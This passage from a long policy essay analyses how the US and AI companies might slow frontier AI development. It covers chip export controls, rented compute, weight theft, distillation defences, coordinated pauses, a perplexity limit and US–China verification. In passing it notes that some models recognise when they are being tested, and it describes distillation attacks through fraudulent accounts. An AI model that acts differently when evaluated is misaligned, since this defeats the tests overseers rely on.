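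The table shows how few chips got through. The first two figures include a similar chip from AMD and come from records that a House of Representatives committee released in November, which Goel summarises in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The others are Reuters figures cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

| Stage | Chips |
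|---|---|
| Sales that companies applied to make, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Sales that BIS approved in the same months | 879,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained | about 10,000 |

The chips in Hong Kong are six times the number that trained GPT-6 Astra, so even with an older design they could have greatly increased Chinese developers' computing power, but Beijing kept them out. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but required the companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under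 case-by-case import licenses*).

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The licences remain legal.

Critics doubt that BIS examined the buyers carefully. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. The New York Times found an empty building at one approved buyer's address, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to the Chinese military, but Business Today's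 *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* notes that three of the four were not on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Commerce Department says applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements.

A developer that slowed down because it expected these controls to protect its lead would have been relying on a policy that one president changed within weeks. China's shortage of H200s in 2026 resulted more from Beijing's choice than from Washington's, and Beijing could also reverse that choice.

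### Computing power rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the newest chips could apparently rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered chips in a foreign data centre that sold computing time to such a company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in South-East Asia.

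The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is less than 1 per cent of the number that trained Astra. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count together towards the limit, and a data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after buying the chips.

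Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightens control over chips that foreign factories make to Chinese companies' designs.

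This measure works much faster than a ban on sales, because a company loses the computing power as soon as it loses the lease. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips soon after the announcement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

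The rule is less certain to last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rented compute all along. If a court disagreed, Chinese companies might regain much of what they lost. BIS will also decide licences case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it grants.

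The rule may also help American developers get more chips. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because so many other buyers are waiting. Some of those buyers are American AI companies. Unless the controls come with a limit on American development, they will partly speed up frontier development in the US.

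### Model weights

Controls on chips and rented compute slow a rival down, but the theft of a model could quickly erase a lead. The US government has done less to protect models than to control chips. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required export licences for the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule removed it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Licences would not have prevented theft anyway. American companies mostly decide for themselves how well to guard their weights.

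Good security takes time to build and has to be ready before the model exists. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, made partly for this purpose, gives some idea of the time involved. There is little evidence of how well such precautions work, because companies disclose little about them and a theft might never become public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in advanced AI short-lived.

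The risk of model theft grows with the length of a slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that a competitor has a 3 per cent chance each month of stealing the leader's best model. The chance of at least one theft is then about 17 per cent over a six-month pause and 31 per cent over a year. A country planning a long pause therefore needs much better security than one planning a short one.

### Distillation

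Developers can act against distillation without waiting for a law, because they control access to their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that models built this way lack the safeguards of the original. If so, limiting distillation would reduce the danger from a rival's models as well as slow the rival's progress.

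Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to copy the models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's announcement that when Claude Fable's filter flags a request as distillation, a weaker model answers it and the user is told of the switch.

ChinaTalk reports the companies' first results. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI measured how often testers acting as attackers could recover its models' hidden reasoning, and says their success rate fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. The figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's is an estimate for real distillers and OpenAI's comes from a test. Neither shows how much Chinese models' progress has slowed.

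Even a 99 per cent cut could leave a useful amount of data. If a cut of 90 to 99 per cent had applied evenly to the 180 million messages that Anthropic says Chinese companies collected, between 1.8 million and 18 million would still have got through. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to greatly improve its small model, though those examples included the full reasoning that American companies now hide.

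Anthropic itself expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards". ChinaTalk thinks the improvement could be game-changing but doubts that it will last without much tighter limits on who can use the models. Such limits would reduce the companies' sales. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect coding, the skill that Chinese companies seem to have copied most.

Governments could help by making it riskier for a company to copy another company's model by training on its answers. Anthropic wants a law stating clearly that such campaigns are illegal, and wants American companies to share information about them. By May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Chip controls may help too, because this kind of training takes a certain amount of compute.

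### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. Chinese chips had taken over the domestic market by August, according to James. But by then Washington had relaxed its controls to allow H200 sales, and China was still pushing to make its own chips. Beijing was restricting the H200 sales to make its companies less dependent on American technology.

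Anthropic adds that China began its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. This weakens the claim that controls caused the drive, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Losing access to American chips in 2022 may have persuaded Beijing that it could never rely on them again, and might explain why it turned down the H200. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

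Chinese factories are unlikely to make up the loss within a year or two, so the objection is stronger against a long halt than against the short slowdowns most American company leaders have in mind.

### How China has responded to the slowdown calls

Amodei's essay asked the industry to slow down and the government to keep restricting China's access to chips, and Chinese critics saw the two requests as one plan. Six days later the state-run Global Times published *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), which accepted that AI raises legitimate safety concerns but said the executives' motive was to keep their market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn short-lived technical leads into lasting barriers for others. Liang Huaixin of the University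 of International Business and Economics said their demands revealed a desire to "preserve US AI advantage".

The newspaper also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and buying enormous amounts of computing power, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had stopped releasing models. Some of this was fair when the article appeared, although OpenAI had already paused some training in August and Anthropic later delayed its own. The newspaper also quoted David Sacks, who had accused the companies of seeking rules that favoured them.

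A state newspaper is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what its leaders privately believe. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media are trying to influence American policy when they call the controls futile. But official statements were similar in tone. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm AI governance. After the November rule, the Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

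If Chinese leaders believe that a slowdown is a plan to contain them, they are less likely to slow down in return. An agreement that froze both countries' progress while the chip controls remained would preserve China's disadvantage. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, as *Triple Risk* suggests, the controls could make it more determined to race, even as they reduced its capacity to do so.

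How American leaders describe the controls may affect how much resentment they cause. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports Amodei on export controls but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. Protecting model weights should cause less resentment than chip controls, because it stops theft rather than purchases that would otherwise be legal. However, the Global Times has also complained about measures against distillation.

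### Whether a larger lead would lead to restraint

The main reply to these objections is that restraint is politically impossible without a secure lead. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese companies are nearly tied, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It expects safety talks with China to go best if the United States has a large lead. Amodei thinks that widening the lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

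Controls could also give the United States something to trade, since China wants the chips. The United States has used them this way before, when President Trump allowed H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, though he did not obtain a limit on AI development in return. But Beijing refused most of the H200s, which suggests that older chips, at least, are now a weak offer.

In the same essay, Amodei warned that misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to 12 months. If he is right, a lead that takes three to five years to build will arrive too late for the first dangerous models, and American companies would have to slow down with roughly the lead they have now. Measures against distillation and rented compute could add to that lead within months, while chipmaking controls would mostly help later.

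The reply also assumes that a government with a larger lead would use it for safety. So far the Trump administration has tightened the controls without proposing to use any of the lead that way. A government could make its intention clearer by answering Qian's question about how large a lead is enough, and by saying what American developers would do once they had it. Without such a commitment, Chinese officials have little reason to believe that the controls are for safety, and American developers have no assurance that they will get to use the lead for it.

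## Agreements to slow down together

A developer can slow down even if it has no lead, provided its rivals slow down too. It can promise them to keep to a slower pace only as long as they match it. If they do, nobody gains ground, so *q*₁ equals *q*₀ in the break-even condition and the term that counts against slowing down disappears.

In the earlier worked example, the total risk was 13 per cent at full speed and 13.6 per cent if the careful developer slowed down alone and lost ground. If both slow down and the rival wastes the extra time, the total falls to 9.8 per cent. If the rival uses the time to cut its own risk from 25 to 20 per cent, the total falls to 8.8 per cent. Similarly, in Gan's model of three companies, one company's restraint achieved only 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would.

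To rely on a promise to slow down together, rivals need a limit they can measure, a way to check that everyone keeps to it, and a response to cheating that comes before the cheater has gained much.

### When a promise is enough

Whether a promise to pause needs a penalty behind it depends on what each state wants. In the scenario Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each state would rather pause if the other does, so it only needs assurance that the other will. In their Preemption scenario, each state would race even if it knew the other had paused, so a promise without a penalty would fail. Their model has only two players, but a real agreement also has to deal with developers that haven't signed.

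A conditional promise can also stall because everyone waits for everyone else to go first. Treaties usually handle this by naming the members that must join before the limits apply. But if the list is too long, one refusal can block the whole agreement. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. AI companies that waited for every developer in the world to join might wait as long.

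The advantage a company gains by cheating depends on how quickly the others respond. If two evenly matched companies agree to advance at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month of lead for every month it goes undetected. If the other company notices after four months and returns to full speed, the cheater keeps a two-month lead. Under Gan's assumption that each month of lead multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.075, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 54 per cent. If nobody noticed for two years, it would have a 12-month lead and a 71 per cent chance.

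A company caught cheating after four months would gain two months, but it would also end an agreement that made its own models safer, so a company that takes the danger seriously has little reason to cheat. The incentive is stronger if AI does much of the research, because a cheater's progress could then accelerate and it could gain far more than two months.

### Hidden progress

Companies can see one another's products but not their unreleased models. If they relied on public releases to check compliance with an agreement, they would therefore discover cheating late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that such a delay makes restraint harder to sustain, even between firms that would both prefer it. In 1983, the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed something related about patent races. A firm slightly ahead can ease off if its rival cannot overtake it unnoticed, but otherwise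 both have to keep working hard. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines the economics of AI races.

Hidden progress also causes false suspicion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring raises an alarm for 80 per cent of cheats, but also for 10 per cent of honest rivals. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is really cheating is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09),

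or 47 per cent. A developer that answered every alarm by returning to full speed would break the agreement by mistake more often than not. If only 1 per cent of honest rivals set off the alarm, the figure would be 90 per cent. Unless the monitoring is that good, the first response to an alarm should be an inspection.

### Companies that pause when one of them finds a danger

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the research organisation GovAI proposed an early agreement of this kind, called coordinated pausing. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses some work, such as further training or release, and tells the other members, who pause similar work. They resume once they have analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

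Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, each company decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure makes it keep its word. In the second, the companies sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause.

Under this scheme the companies stop when somebody finds a danger, so they don't have to agree on a speed in advance. But a company that tests less will find fewer dangers, and under the weaker versions it could let its competitors keep working by not looking. The common auditor largely removes that temptation. The scheme also depends on tests detecting the danger before the model can do harm, and some models now recognise when they are being tested.

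### Amodei's three steps

The first step proposed in Amodei's September essay is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A competitor that trusted the evaluators could learn that a company had broken a promise before the company released a product.

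In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. The steps need not happen in order. Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

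Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators, but they still have less access than employees do, as Mowshowitz complains. This matters for any later agreement to slow down, because a company could hide a forbidden project in work that evaluators don't see.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. A limit that keeps every company in its present position benefits the leader most, so the companies behind have a reason to distrust a limit that the leader drafted.

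### A limit measured by perplexity

An agreement on pace needs something to measure. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are *n* of them, then

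log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

The table uses figures OpenAI published for its own models, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports them. The formula gives the last two columns.

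| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly emerge as models get better at prediction. He doesn't know which abilities will appear in the range shown in the table's last row. He wants developers to agree on how to test such models before anyone uses them, and to set "common limits" that nobody crosses until researchers can monitor AI much better. That range is a forecast, and he has not proposed it as the limit. His example of a milestone in monitoring is a successor to the current method of having one system read another's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

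He has some reason for haste, because he thinks AI could help find better pretraining methods as early as 2027 and that progress might then move too fast for monitoring to keep up. Publishing the scores also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, a small concession of the kind a conditional agreement needs.

The measure has technical problems, some of which developers could fix. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and for each the −ln *p* terms sum to 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both the same score, and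 OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

The companies would also have to test on the same text. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which rivals don't have. An outside evaluator could hold a shared sample that no developer had trained on.

A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before answering. An industry limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost everything OpenAI built until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since, so a limit would restrict more now. But a company that reached it could put its computing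 power into the later stages, much as OpenAI moved chips to other models in August.

Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and Mint's *Explained* lists another of his caveats. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement could bring a large jump in ability, so a limit set slightly too low might permit a very dangerous model.

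Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, argued that a company could easily raise its model's perplexity score on purpose without losing the abilities it cares about, though Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Stein-Perlman also objected to any limit on finished models, because researchers would keep finding better methods while it was in force. A company could jump ahead as soon as the limit lifted, and a rival that stole the methods might end the slowdown at once. He prefers limits on computing power or a required delay before release. A researcher at the testing organisation METR, speaking for himself, thought perplexity was a better measure of pace than compute, since much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A workable agreement would probably need to measure both perplexity and compute.

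### Competition law

Even companies that trusted one another might break the law by agreeing to slow down. American competition law treats a deal between competitors to restrict output much like a deal to fix prices, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to let competitors argue that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies that jointly delayed their models would be making nearly the same argument.

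A public offer to slow down if competitors do is especially risky under antitrust law because it can look like an invitation to collude. Companies have safer options. Each can adopt its own policy and let others copy it without any agreement, which is how safety policies spread after 2023. They can agree on testing standards, which restrict output much less than an agreement to slow down. They may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. Congress could exempt an agreement on pace from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already partly protects voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

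### What companies and their staff have signed

Nobody has agreed on a limit to the pace of AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. In July employees of the frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase that Amodei later used for his own plan. A copy of the signatory list from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, which leaves at most 18 from xAI and everywhere else. The total later reached 1,386, according to the reference list of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

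Pachocki was among the first to sign. The letter shows that many people at the leading companies want a slower pace, and a rival might reasonably take that as evidence of how those companies would behave. But employees cannot commit their employers to slowing down, and the companies with the fewest signatures are among those whose restraint is most in doubt.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, so it covers all the main American developers. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, dismisses the accord as self-regulation and asks Congress to license frontier AI before any more developers sell shares to the public. It argues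 that insurance and compensation can't make up for a catastrophe, so regulation has to come beforehand.

With no limit on speed, the Accord's auditors have nothing to enforce on pace. They could be useful later, because an agreement to slow down would need somebody to check it. Sam Altman said that the companies had agreed under the Accord to establish safety standards, and that discussing perplexity could further that aim. As of Pachocki's essay, no other company had accepted a common limit, and Exame notes that the essay announced neither an agreement nor a rule.

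### A waiting period in one country

A law can bind every American developer without relying on conditional promises or an exemption from competition law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments before a company starts training a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. A government agency or approved outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Officials could block training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities.

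The most direct limit on speed is a waiting period. After training a model much more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design and builds its successors without people taking part. Researchers would use the time to study the new model.

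The rule sets a minimum time for each round of that cycle. If AI could eventually train and test a successor in 30 days, a company could complete about 12 rounds a year without a wait, four with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. Anthropic compares its voluntary 14-day version to a reactor's control rod, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That version would still allow about eight rounds. The wait therefore matters little while people do most of the research, and more as AI takes over that work.

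During the wait, a company could keep improving its next model with its staff and older models. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the periods are too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The rule would also need to define what counts as helping to build a successor. For example, it might or might not forbid an engineer from asking the new model to repair a data-processing program. Evaluators could check the company's usage logs once that definition was settled.

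Other critics doubt that regulators could judge when a model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, so approving models one by one might let companies go on as before with official approval. Mowshowitz expects that a company could easily game the required risk reports if it wanted to. These objections apply less to a fixed waiting period than to the rest of the law, since an inspector only has to check dates and usage.

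Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. Amodei says that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities and that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

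A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

An American law of either kind would still be a unilateral slowdown. The waiting period resembles Gan's rule about older models, which raised the chance of catastrophe when a second country kept racing. Amodei replies that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China in other ways, mainly through the chip controls. That is plausible for a wait of two or three months in each round while people still direct most research. If AI research became fast enough for the wait to matter greatly, a rival that didn't wait could also gain much more during that time.

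### Counting chips

An agreement between the United States and China would remove that problem if each could check that the other was complying. The most detailed plan Gan discusses is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would stop advancing AI in 2035, when it matched top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, companies could train models only in audited centres, and research would be open to both sides.

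The precedent is nuclear arms control. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers that each could count by satellite, and in 1987 they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their territory. The two governments did not trust each other, but each could check the other's compliance. Such agreements are rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that inspections good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy attack. AI companies face a similar problem when evaluators ask for the same access as an employee, because someone who can find a forbidden project can also see valuable methods.

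Inspectors could reasonably count chips, because few factories make advanced ones and large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity. Software is much harder to monitor, because a better algorithm leaves no trace outside the computer that runs it and lets a small cluster do the work of a large one. An AI that improves itself would produce many such algorithms. The main objection to modelling AI agreements on missile treaties is that inspectors could confirm that the number of chips had not changed while each chip became far more productive.

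Small violations of a pause could matter. In Gan's model of competing companies, a quarter of the computing power gives half the speed. If the same relation held for much smaller amounts, a country that hid 1 per cent of its computing power could advance at a tenth of its normal speed. Over a five-year pause, it would gain six months of progress.

The danger also grows as the pause continues, which is what Gan means by saying that agreements have a clock. If factories go on making chips, both countries have more computing power each year, so whichever one cheats could make the same progress sooner. Suppose that a secret programme would need 12 months to catch the frozen frontier when a pause begins. By the end of the fifth year, the same share of computing power would do the work in about two months if computing power doubles every two years, or in 11 days if it doubles every year. Inspectors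 who needed three months to notice a violation would then be too late.

A treaty could slow the growth of computing power during a pause by limiting new chips as well as training. It could also require more frequent inspections as computing power grows. A shorter pause would leave less time for computing power and algorithms to advance. A 2025 treaty plan would limit both computing power and research into algorithms, although the limits on research would be the hardest to verify.

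### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other keeps that promise. After President Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks that it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported. China called the talks the China–US AI Dialogue. Amodei praised these steps.

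A channel for incidents could help an agreement survive false alarms, because a government that saw something suspicious could ask about it. But the channel does not limit either country's development, and the two governments announced nothing that would let either inspect the other.

### Whether China would agree

China has some reasons to accept a verified limit. Its regulators already worry about AI escaping control. A pause would also stop China from falling further behind the United States, which has several times as much computing power. If AI comes to do most of the research, that advantage could turn a US lead of months into one of years. In Gan's model, a pause by both countries makes each better off by lowering the risk and cost of development, without changing either country's chance of eventual control.

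But Beijing may object to that chance. A limit that holds each country in its current position would preserve the American lead, and Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement while keeping its export controls. China would promise not to catch up and get no chips in return. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard joins a pause only if it is afraid enough of losing control. Official Chinese warnings about AI don't show whether China's leaders are that afraid, and in its reply to Amodei, the state newspaper treated the slowdown as a way to keep China behind.

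China would also have to consider what happens after the pause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that another state could no longer defend its sovereignty. The first state knows whether it would abuse that power, but the second has to guess. The paper adapts James Fearon's work on deterrence, in which a country tries to prove that it will fight, to the problem of proving that it won't exploit a victory. Promises can't prove this, because a state that planned to dominate would make the same ones. A more convincing signal is one that such a state would lose too much by sending, such as giving foreign inspectors access that would expose preparations to use the technology against others.

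The American side of the bargain is uncertain too. Trump has said that he wants to keep the United States ahead, and a government that considers the dangers a hoax has no reason to promise restraint in exchange for China's. Even Amodei, who supports talks, calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, following Scott Alexander, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he said yes, Beijing would learn that he is willing to accept a joint pause, which it cannot learn from chip controls and essays about authoritarian rivals.

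China has not yet refused a verifiable offer to slow down, so its unwillingness is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Governments could test it with a promise much smaller than a pause, such as notifying each other before very large training runs and letting inspectors confirm the number of chips. If China refused reciprocal terms like these, that would be better evidence of its unwillingness than anything Bessent has cited.
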